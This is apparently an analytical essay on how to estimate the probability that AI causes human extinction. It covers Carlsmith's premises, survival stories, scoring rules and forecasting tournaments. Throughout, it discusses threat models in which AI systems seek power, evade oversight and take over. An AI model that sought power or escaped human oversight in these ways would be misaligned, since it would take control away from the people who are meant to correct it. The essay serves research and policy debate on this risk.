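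The estimated risk depends heavily on which past cases AI is compared with. Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that after n cases without an event, the chance that it happens in the next case is 1 in n + 2. If AI follows 20 technologies that transformed society, none of which killed everyone, this rule gives a risk of about 4.5%. If it follows 10,000 notable inventions, the risk is 0.01%. The two answers differ by a factor of about 450, although both rely on the same history.

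A good theory can make up for the lack of past cases. No human has seen an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear weapons tests to work out how large an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Some researchers have tried to estimate how much computing power AGI needs by assuming it needs as much as the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption much weaker than the physics of asteroids, and point out that it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of AGI. Anyone who uses a model must also allow for the chance that the model is wrong, and must estimate that chance from evidence outside the model.

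That leaves judgement, and they call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". A good record on elections might justify trusting a forecaster about the next election without hearing reasons, but they see no evidence that this skill carries over to predicting human extinction.

Their conclusion is about government. They think officials must be able to explain their decisions to the public, and shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, and they think companies may find such forecasts helpful. So someone could accept their whole argument about policy and still think it reasonable to have a credence in the extinction claim.

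The blogger Scott Alexander had already defended such credences in an essay they cite, *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He says everyone agrees that a team of experts may call a Mars landing by 2050 "very unlikely". But reaching Pluto by then is also very unlikely, and so is reaching the Andromeda galaxy, which would require new physics. To distinguish these cases, people can either keep inventing phrases or use percentages.

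Alexander also denies that a precise number is a claim to precise knowledge. The chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin, and also for a coin that someone knows is biased without knowing which way. To him, a probability describes the balance between outcomes, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask. He thinks people know enough about AI to move away from 50%, because most technologies don't destroy the world, although AI is more likely to do so than a mundane technology such as a new way of cracking walnuts. He puts the chance that AI destroys all humans before 2100 at 20%.

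Numbers are also easier to check for mistakes than words. The person who put extinction at one in a million but would jump to one in a thousand after a cyberattack had contradicted themselves. If they had said "extremely unlikely, but a big attack would worry me", nobody would have noticed. Numbers also make changes in opinion easier to see. On Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts, the combined estimate that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion. The invasion showed that these forecasters had been right to worry, but a similar rise in estimates of extinction risk might reflect either new evidence or a change of mood.

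Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that people can assign probabilities to unique events. They say they object to the quality of these particular estimates and to their use in policy, and they allow that better estimates might become possible. The remaining dispute is about how much support there is for a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, rather than whether that figure is meaningful. Alexander agrees that the support must come from the reasoning behind a number.

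Alexander's coins also show that a single probability leaves out how easily new evidence would change it. If a coin that someone knows to be fair lands heads ten times in a row, the chance of heads on the next toss is still 50%. If they instead began by considering every degree of bias equally likely, the chance is now about 92%. Both probabilities were 50% before the first toss. An estimate of extinction risk is more like the second, so a government has more reason to pay for research before relying on it. Alexander is right that people can ask how much evidence lies behind a number, but often nobody asks when a bare figure passes from a forecaster to a newspaper to a minister.

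Narayanan and Kapoor make such judgements themselves. They write that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk, a claim about probability with no better reference class than the estimates they reject. They also call a 15% risk of doom about a thousand times too high to count as optimism, which puts their threshold for optimism at around 0.015%. They could reply that people who want to restrict others' freedom have the burden of proof, which may be a good principle for governments but isn't a reason to think the risk is low.

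### Carlsmith's six premises

Forecasters who accept that they must show their reasoning often divide the question into parts. In the best-known attempt, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gave a credence to each of six premises about the period up to 2070, assuming each time that the earlier premises were true. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports the results when a group of superforecasters assessed the same premises in 2023.

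| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that make plans, understand power, and outdo the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
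| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six together | 5.1% | 0.2% |

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note on the change gives no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones he had reconsidered. He had already warned that the numbers were unstable. His central estimate had varied between about 1% and 10%, partly with his mood, and the highest values he found reasonable for each premise gave about 40%.

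Both totals estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe, not of extinction. Carlsmith uses the term for an event that drastically reduces the potential value of humanity's future, and people could lose power permanently without dying out. He also leaves out deliberate misuse and everything after 2070. Estimating the probability of extinction would require replacing the last premise with the chance that the loss of power kills everyone, then adding the risks from misuse and from the years after 2070.

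In the table, the superforecasters are more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises but much more optimistic about whether people would contain the damage. They gave 5% to a permanent loss of power, compared with his 40%. Carlsmith points out that the difference on the last premise is partly about values, since two people can expect the same future and disagree about how bad it is. If the superforecasters had used his 95% for that premise, their total would have been about 0.5%.

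But knowing where people disagree doesn't settle who is right. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) examines the idea that AI systems with many different goals would all seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. The paper argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of this idea and that none of the leading defences establishes one. In a review of Carlsmith's report, Thorstad gave the third premise a probability of 0.1% and put the overall risk at 0.00002%. Nate Soares reviewed the same report and put the risk above 77%, nearly four million times higher. Both had studied the argument carefully, and dividing it into premises did little to bring their estimates closer.

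### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask instead how humanity might survive, and identify four "survival stories". Scientific barriers might stop anyone from building extremely powerful AI, or humanity might ban the research. If such systems are built, their goals might give them no reason to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

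The paper raises a problem for each story. So much money and talent is going into AI that a scientific barrier is less likely to hold. A ban requires rival countries and companies to give up large benefits together. AI systems may come into conflict with people over resources, or because people try to control them. Oversight has to become more reliable as the systems become more powerful. Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail. The table shows some of the paper's examples, which give each safeguard's chance of working if the earlier ones have failed.

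| Character | Scientific barrier works | Ban works | Goals are safe | Oversight works | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in safe goals | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

If each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing, the risk is about 6%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is about 66%. The pessimist's estimate is nine times the strong optimist's for each safeguard and 6,561 times the strong optimist's for the overall risk. Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is too confident and that a risk of at least 5% is hard to avoid. Someone who is 80% sure that one of the first two safeguards will work still needs to be 75% sure that the goals or the oversight will save humanity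 to bring the risk down to 5%.

Their figures cover a few thousand years and include futures in which a few humans survive or people can no longer make meaningful choices. The risk of extinction by 2100 could therefore be far lower. A scientific barrier that fails in 2500 would count as a failure in their table but would not affect the claim about extinction by 2100.

The method is useful because it makes optimists explain which safeguard they are relying on. But asking people to defend survival doesn't show that survival is unlikely. They may have good reason to think that some safeguard will work even if they can't say which one.

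The risk that all four safeguards fail depends heavily on whether they would fail for the same reason. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 5% chance that AI is so hard to control that each safeguard fails 80% of the time, and a 95% chance that it is manageable and each fails only 5% of the time. Each safeguard then has an overall failure rate of 8.75%. Multiplying the four rates together gives a risk of 0.006%, but the true risk is about 2%, roughly 350 times higher, because one safeguard's failure is a strong sign that AI is hard to control and that the others will fail too. Cappelen and colleagues allow for this by asking for the chance of each failure given the earlier ones, though the calculation is still limited by how well people can imagine those failures.

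### The multiple-stage objection

Many pessimists distrust this way of estimating risk because they think it invites a mistake they call the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith describes three versions of it. People may fail to imagine what the world would be like if the earlier premises were true, and so give the later ones too little credence. They may also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the total. The conclusion may also be true even if a premise is false, since a catastrophe could happen in a way the argument leaves out.

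A comment on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, a post that collects responses to the report, illustrates the second version. Someone could add almost certain premises to the list, such as that the vacuum of space has not collapsed by then. If people are too modest to assign any of them more than 99%, ten such premises multiply to about 90%, and the estimate falls by about a tenth for no reason.

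The superforecasters' answers are consistent with the objection. Their medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but when they estimated the whole risk directly, their median was 1%. Multiplying a group's medians can give a different result from taking the median of each member's total, so the gap doesn't prove a bias. The direct estimate could also be the mistaken one. Carlsmith tried to check his own estimate by rewriting his argument with three premises, and again got about 5%. But he already knew the first answer and was trying to keep his figures consistent, so the agreement is weak evidence.

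He also replies that forecasting the conclusion directly can hide how many things have to go wrong. This seems right, because people who look only at a vivid ending tend to forget the steps that lead to it.

The deeper disagreement is about what survival requires. In the framework of Cappelen and colleagues, one working safeguard is enough, so four safeguards that each work 90% of the time leave a risk of 0.01%. Soares argued in his review that survival may instead need several things to go right together. If humanity needed all four safeguards, the same 90% figures would give a risk of about 34%. Which structure is right depends on how AI systems would behave and how people would respond, and the rules of probability can't settle that. Anyone who multiplies the probabilities before settling it has already assumed much of the answer.

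Some critics think a low total is implausible whatever the method. A commenter on the forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that a 5% risk by 2070 implies 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen, which seemed "an awful lot of confidence". But 95% confidence isn't excessive in itself. Someone drawing a ball from an urn with equal numbers of twenty colours, one of them red, should be 95% sure of not drawing red. Carlsmith's own argument similarly felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future are usually wrong. He also noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

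### Possibilities nobody has listed

A likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence would be if the extinction claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. But the claim could be true or false in countless ways, and nobody has thought of them all. When people think of a new possibility, they have to take credence from the old ones, and Bayes' theorem doesn't determine how much.

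In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those only God knows. They want to move more catastrophes from the third group into the second. They warn against what Nassim Taleb named the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record.

Carpenter and colleagues base their proposal for AI on an exercise that the US government already requires of insurers. A recent version described a car bomb in Atlanta with 100 pounds of explosive and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, and gave the street corner, the time and the wind direction. Nothing like it had happened, but the detail allowed insurers to estimate their losses. Under the proposal, one team would write a detailed story of an AI catastrophe, and a separate group of underwriters would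 estimate how often such an event might happen and how much damage it would do. An agency would publish both, add the result to a running estimate of the total risk, and commission the next story.

The expected yearly loss from a type of catastrophe is its yearly frequency multiplied by its average loss. An event that would happen once in 200 years and cost $40 billion adds $200 million a year to the total. If the event has no precedent, an analyst who studies only past events will miss it unless they think of it themselves. With a 25% chance of thinking of it, they underestimate the expected loss by $150 million a year on average.

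The separation between writers and underwriters is the best part of the proposal. People who have spent weeks writing a detailed story are poor judges of how likely it is. Experienced underwriters who had no part in writing it may decide that it is nearly impossible, so the process could lower people's estimates as well as raise them.

But if the underwriters are wrong, they may never find out. Carpenter and colleagues' model assumes that errors in the estimated losses average out to zero, and they admit that there is no real catastrophe to check the estimates against. If all the underwriters share a mistaken view of AI, more stories will not correct it. Long lists can also mislead. People may give each extra story a small probability that it doesn't deserve, which tends to push the total up, just as extra premises tend to pull it down.

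The method does not measure catastrophes that nobody has imagined, and Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that people who speculate systematically may become overconfident and forget about them. Extinction is also a difficult case for a method that borrows from insurance, because an underwriter can price the contaminated buildings in Atlanta but would not know what value to assign to the loss of everyone.

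Unlisted possibilities could make disaster less likely as well as more likely. There may be ways to survive that nobody has thought of, and Cappelen and colleagues suggest adding a category for them. If each of the four safeguards has a 50% chance of failing, and some unknown fifth one would save humanity in 20% of the cases where all four fail, the risk falls from 6.25% to 5%. But Carlsmith describes his total as a lower bound, because AI systems could seize power in ways that his premises don't cover. An incomplete list of futures is therefore another reason to avoid extreme credences, but not a reason to raise or lower an estimate in general.

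### Ranges instead of single numbers

Some philosophers conclude that a single credence is too exact for a question like this, so they let a person hold a range, or "imprecise probability", such as 1% to 10%. Cappelen and colleagues describe a hesitant pessimist who gives each safeguard between a 5% and a 25% chance of working, which puts the risk between about 32% and 81% (their paper gives the lower figure as 24%, apparently by mistake).

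A range of probabilities lets people show how little they know. A fair coin gets 50%, while a coin with an unknown bias might get a range of 10% to 90%. People with ranges can also avoid a Dutch book. Someone whose range for a claim is 1% to 10% will buy a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for up to 1 cent, and sell one for 10 cents or more. At prices in between, they do neither. The Dutch book argument for exact credences assumes that everyone has one price at which they would take either side of a bet, which is not true of people with ranges.

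The philosopher Adam Elga has shown that refusing to bet can mean missing a certain gain. Suppose a person puts the probability that a company will build AGI by 2040 at between 10% and 80%. One bet wins $15 if this happens and loses $10 if it doesn't, and a second loses $10 if it happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is sure to gain $5. But each bet has an expected loss at one end of the person's range, so they may refuse the first and then the second, and miss the $5.

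Evidence can also fail to narrow a range of credences. To update a range, a person applies Bayes' theorem to every credence inside it. If the range runs from 0.38% to 3%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 turns it into 1.1% to 8.5%, which is wider in percentage points than before. Someone who claims to know nothing might choose every value between 0% and 100%. However strong the evidence they see, their range will stay the same, because some credences in it are so close to 0% or 100% that the evidence barely moves them.

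Alexander dismisses probabilities about probabilities as abstruse and not well defined outside simple examples. The objection has some force against ranges too, because their ends need as much justification as a single number does. A range from 0.38% to 3% excludes Alexander's 20% and Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within ten years. A range that included the estimates of everyone who reviewed Carlsmith's report would run from 0.00002% to above 77%, and would be useless to anyone who wanted advice. Anyone who chooses a narrower range has to explain, with reasons about AI rather than probability, why the estimates outside it are unreasonable.

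## Whether accuracy on settled questions supports long-range forecasts

People can have good reason to trust an estimate without following the reasoning behind it. A patient who knows no medicine can prefer a doctor whose diagnoses are usually right. Some forecasters have measured records on elections, wars and prices. Hundreds of people, some with such records and some without, have made numerical forecasts about AI. If skill on settled questions carries over to questions about 2100, people could use these records to choose between extinction risk estimates of 0.38% and 3% before anyone fully understands what AI will do.

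### The 2022 tournament

Both figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a contest sponsored by a US intelligence agency (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The experts specialised in various threats, including nuclear war and pandemics, and the 3% is the median for the AI specialists.

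*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up of either superforecasters or experts. The organisers then merged the two kinds of group for a second round of debate and new forecasts. They rewarded accuracy and also paid people for persuading others. The longest forecasts couldn't be judged until 2100, so for those the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers.

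The medians don't show how much people within each group disagreed. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less, which is below the superforecasters' median. The corresponding figures for superforecasters were 1% and almost zero.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views. This would be puzzling if both were Bayesians considering the same evidence. The researchers think people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no result was likely to embarrass them. In support, they note that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

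Ordinary short-range forecasts paired with extreme long-range ones can come from motivated reasoning, but they can also come from a sincerely held theory that implies little unusual in the near term. Someone who thinks AI will behave well until it is powerful enough to take over, for example, would make both kinds of forecast.

### What the first answers showed

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate on the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by the middle of 2025. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

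Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual results on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
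| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes about two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The outcomes are far from independent, because a single unexpected improvement in language models would produce all four. If they were independent, a person who had trusted the two groups equally on AI progress should now favour the experts by about 65 to 1. Because they are not, the ratio could be little more than 4 to 1 in the experts' favour.

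The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.60 million from the experts and 0.32 million from the superforecasters. On these questions, the experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

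Individual participants also failed to beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extrapolating the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the medians did not beat trend extrapolation. Many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, and such questions favor forecasters who expect little change.

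The Institute wanted to know whether accurate forecasters take a particular view of long-term risk. It found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and estimates of each risk, none of them statistically significant. Epoch AI, a research group, reports a similar result from an AI Digest survey it helped to analyse, which asked 421 people how AI would progress during 2025. Those who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected this later.

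These results are weak evidence against a link. With about 170 people, a correlation below roughly 0.15 is hard to tell from chance, and 38 questions measure each person's skill only crudely, which would make a real correlation look smaller. But the accuracy of the superforecasters and the experts so far is not a reason to dismiss either group's forecasts about extinction.

### Brier and log scores

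Forecasting tournaments grade probabilities with a scoring rule. The two usual rules both depend on *f*, the probability that a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, write them as follows:

Brier score = 2 × (1 − *f*)²

Log score = ln(*f*)

A perfect forecast scores 0 under both. The worst Brier score is 2, while the log score has no lower limit.

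| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0002 | −0.01 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 10% | 1.62 | −2.30 |
| 1% | 1.960 | −4.61 |
| 0.01% | 1.9996 | −9.21 |
| 0% | 2 | minus infinity |

Both rules are "proper", which means forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. Suppose someone thinks rain is 70% likely. If they report 70%, they can expect a Brier score of 0.42. If they exaggerate to 90%, they will do better when it rains but much worse when it doesn't, and their expected score worsens to 0.50.

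The Brier and log scores differ most on unlikely events. If a disaster happens, the Brier score gives almost the same penalty to a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance and one who gave it 0.01%, while the log score penalises the second twice as heavily. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock prefer the log score for existential risks for this reason. If a forecaster gives an event zero probability and it happens, the log penalty is infinite, so later forecasts cannot make up for it as they can under the Brier score.

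The log score also fits the Bayesian account, because the gap between two people's log scores on a question is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave to what happened. The experts' 65-to-1 advantage on the four AI questions, for example, is a lead of about 4.2 points.

### Whether anyone could detect an exaggerated small risk

A forecaster could be good at everyday questions and still exaggerate rare dangers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, in practice, nobody could detect this from a track record. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions about events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million questions to be 95% sure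 that F would get the better log score, and about a trillion for the Brier score.

The numbers are so large because F and G answer different questions. Most of the difference between their scores is then luck, since one of them may get more events that are hard to predict. Tournaments can cancel out this luck by giving everyone the same questions. F and G then tie on every event with a probability of 1% or more, and their scores can differ only on the remaining 1% of questions.

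The calculation for the log score is short. Call G's floor ε, so here ε is 0.01. For an event with a true probability *p* below ε, F's average advantage is

*p* ln(*p*/ε) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − ε))

Averaged over all questions, including ties, this comes to about ε²/4 per question, and the variance of the difference between their scores is also about ε²/4. After *n* questions, F's expected lead is therefore *n*ε²/4, with a standard deviation of √*n* × ε/2. F has a 95% chance of being ahead once the expected lead reaches 1.645 standard deviations, at about *n* = 10.8/ε². With a floor of 1%, that is 108,000 questions. The same method gives about 8.1/ε² for the Brier score, or 81,000 questions.

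Organisers who suspected G of exaggerating could also skip the questions on which F and G agree.

| Questions needed for a 95% chance that F scores better | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions for F and G | About 100 million | About 1 trillion |
| The same questions, with probabilities from 0% to 100% | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| The same questions, all about events below 1% | 1,080 | 810 |

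In the bottom row, G gives each of the 1,080 events a 1% chance, which implies that about 11 of them will happen. Their true probabilities average 0.5%, so about five should.

Larger exaggerations can be detected with fewer questions. Suppose one person gives each of 300 independent dangers a 3% chance and another gives each a 0.38% chance, matching the two medians for extinction. About nine of the dangers will occur if the first person is right, and about one if the second is. Whoever is right has a better than 95% chance of getting the higher log score.

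Forecasting records could in principle show whether forecasters exaggerate rare risks, but Narayanan and Kapoor are right that existing records don't test for this. Nobody has 300 independent dangers that resemble human extinction from AI, and a forecaster who is well calibrated on rare floods may not be on other kinds of rare disaster. The number of questions needed also rises quickly for smaller probabilities. To detect the bias of a forecaster who never goes below 0.01%, organisers would need about 108,000 questions, all about events less likely than that. Real forecasters also make other mistakes, so detecting this bias would take even more questions.

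The superforecasters earned their reputation on quite different questions. According to *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022), the organisers of the original contests chose events that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening, because forecasters can't show much skill on questions that are nearly certain. On more than 400 such questions, the superforecasters' average Brier scores were 25% to 70% better than their competitors'. Tetlock and his co-authors, who helped to discover the superforecasters, expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, but they say nobody knows how quickly.

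Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the log score pushes estimates up. Someone who is unsure of a small probability can avoid a very large penalty by reporting the higher end of their range. But the log score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the average of their range. A person who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% should report 0.505%. This looks high only because the larger figure dominates the average, and it isn't an exaggeration because it is the correct probability for someone with those beliefs.

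### Reciprocal scoring

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100 against the outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposes dividing people with strong forecasting records into two separate teams and rewarding each person for coming close to the other team's median forecast. The forecasters learn their results in days. The tournament used this method for its long-range questions.

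People who are rewarded for agreeing may settle on an answer without doing any work. In one of the paper's examples, Anna, Bob and Charlie must estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. Each can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If they all say zero, they win, and none of them has a reason to change their answer.

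Karger and his co-authors rule out the lazy solutions by making three assumptions. The first is that everyone knows Anna always does the serious work. The second is that the prize is large enough to be worth the effort. The third is that anyone who does the work expects others who do it to reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the work too.

Scoring forecasters on how well they predict each other's forecasts has worked well on questions with known answers. In an experiment that randomly assigned forecasters to different scoring rules, those scored this way were as accurate as those scored on real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than people with no incentive to be accurate. The researchers also used the method to rank 13 American policies by their effect on deaths from COVID-19, and judged that the ranking held up in hindsight.

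The assumption that careful people will reach the same answer looks false for extinction, since superforecasters and AI experts argued for months and still disagreed widely. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the tournament's published medians now give future participants figures they can easily copy. Someone who expects the other team to forecast about 0.38% can start from that figure and skip the research.

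Reciprocal scoring can also penalise a person for being right. A forecaster who finds a strong reason to put the risk at 10%, but expects the other team to say 1%, scores best by answering 1%. Karger and his co-authors reply that a large team will probably find the same reason. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. This reply works if the reason is an obscure document, but in disputes about AI, people on both sides usually know the main arguments and disagree about how strong they are.

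In the tournament, the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were, so reciprocal scoring would lower their scores. Their misjudgment of other people is evidence about AI only to the extent that those people were right, which the method was supposed to establish. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call such measures a "silver standard" and advise treating them warily.

### Forecasts that events overtook

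The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts, as well as from superforecasters and members of the public. Its questions concern dates well before 2100, and some of the forecasts already look too cautious.

In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, but it still reached the score forecast for 2030 about five years early.

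The panel also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with the company's AI. This alone doesn't show that 60% was too low, because events with a 60% chance usually happen. The early date is better evidence, because if the chance were the same every year, it would be only about 6% a year. The panel could reasonably have thought a solution was more likely in later years, but then it would have given 2026 an even lower chance.

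In a survey wave published in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median dates of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. An expert who held both median views would therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%, not 50%.

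The survey resolves this question by asking whether most panelists agree that AGI exists, so respondents have to predict the panel's opinion as well as the technology. Such questions are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* includes an exchange in which a reader thanks the Institute for correcting its account of an earlier question of this kind after the blogger titotal explained the error.

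In the same wave, the experts forecast the longest software task that an AI model would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. Before the survey closed in May, the testing organisation METR reported that a model from Anthropic had reached 3.1 hours.

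Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI. Respondents to the AI Digest's survey expected the best score on a test of fixing real software bugs to be 88% at the end of 2025, but it was 80.9%. They were almost exactly right about a very hard mathematics test. They underestimated the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, expecting $16 billion when it reached $30.4 billion. Raising every forecast would have made some of these less accurate.

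### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote *AI 2027*, has made errors in both directions. In that scenario, AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

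The group's next forecasts were too slow, if METR's latest estimate is right. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made only small changes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and wrote that better models and evidence had left them feeling "somewhat more confident".

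METR then estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate from this that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large a speed-up by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. The forecasters all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

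Bayes' theorem requires a big revision after surprising evidence, so making one is no sign of bad reasoning. But people should also trust a model less when something happens that it made very unlikely. Lifland and his co-authors accept this and have started to look for what went wrong. The evidence is also uncertain, since METR would not be surprised if the true rate of progress were anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. If it were at the low end of that range, the gap between the August model and the evidence would be much smaller.

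Other people also revised their views. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Both were reacting to METR's report, so their agreement with the AI Futures Project adds little evidence beyond it. Mowshowitz also describes many sceptics. At least people will be able to check some of these forecasts by the end of 2027.

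### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems may soon provide much longer track records than people can. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters. The Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically level with the superforecasters in July 2026. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events. However, the Institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to adjust statistically for the systems and superforecasters answering different questions.

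An AI system could answer 1,000 questions about rare events in a day, which would take a person years. Researchers could therefore find out whether the system exaggerates small risks, at least for kinds of event that happen often enough somewhere in the world to provide answers. But the system would still have no past cases of human extinction by AI to learn from.

### From months to decades

The best argument that forecasting skill carries over is that much of it seems general. Superforecasters stayed accurate for several years across many subjects, using habits such as looking up how often similar events have happened and revising their views in small steps. People who apply these habits to elections may also apply them to AI.

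But these forecasting habits work best when the future resembles the past. Someone who always predicts that nothing will change has a perfect record on human extinction so far, and would have the same record even if extinction were near. A superforecaster may have much better reasons for a low estimate of extinction risk, but a history of correctly predicting that unusual things won't happen isn't enough to show that.

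Short-range questions also do little to distinguish between people who disagree about the long run. Suppose one person expects some measure of AI's ability to double every year, and another expects it to grow by a factor of 2.2. After a year, their predictions differ by 10%, which other errors can easily hide. After twenty years, they differ by a factor of almost seven. One of them could be right about the distant future and still have nearly the same score as the other today. This is another reason not to conclude much from the lack of correlation between accuracy and views on risk.

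Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock think forecasters can be useful even if they can see only one to five years ahead. They expect the most helpful to be those who update quickly as evidence comes in, so that governments can adjust in time. This approach makes sense if there are years of warning about AI developments, but with only months, even quick updaters may be too late. The surprises of 2026 make that possibility harder to dismiss.

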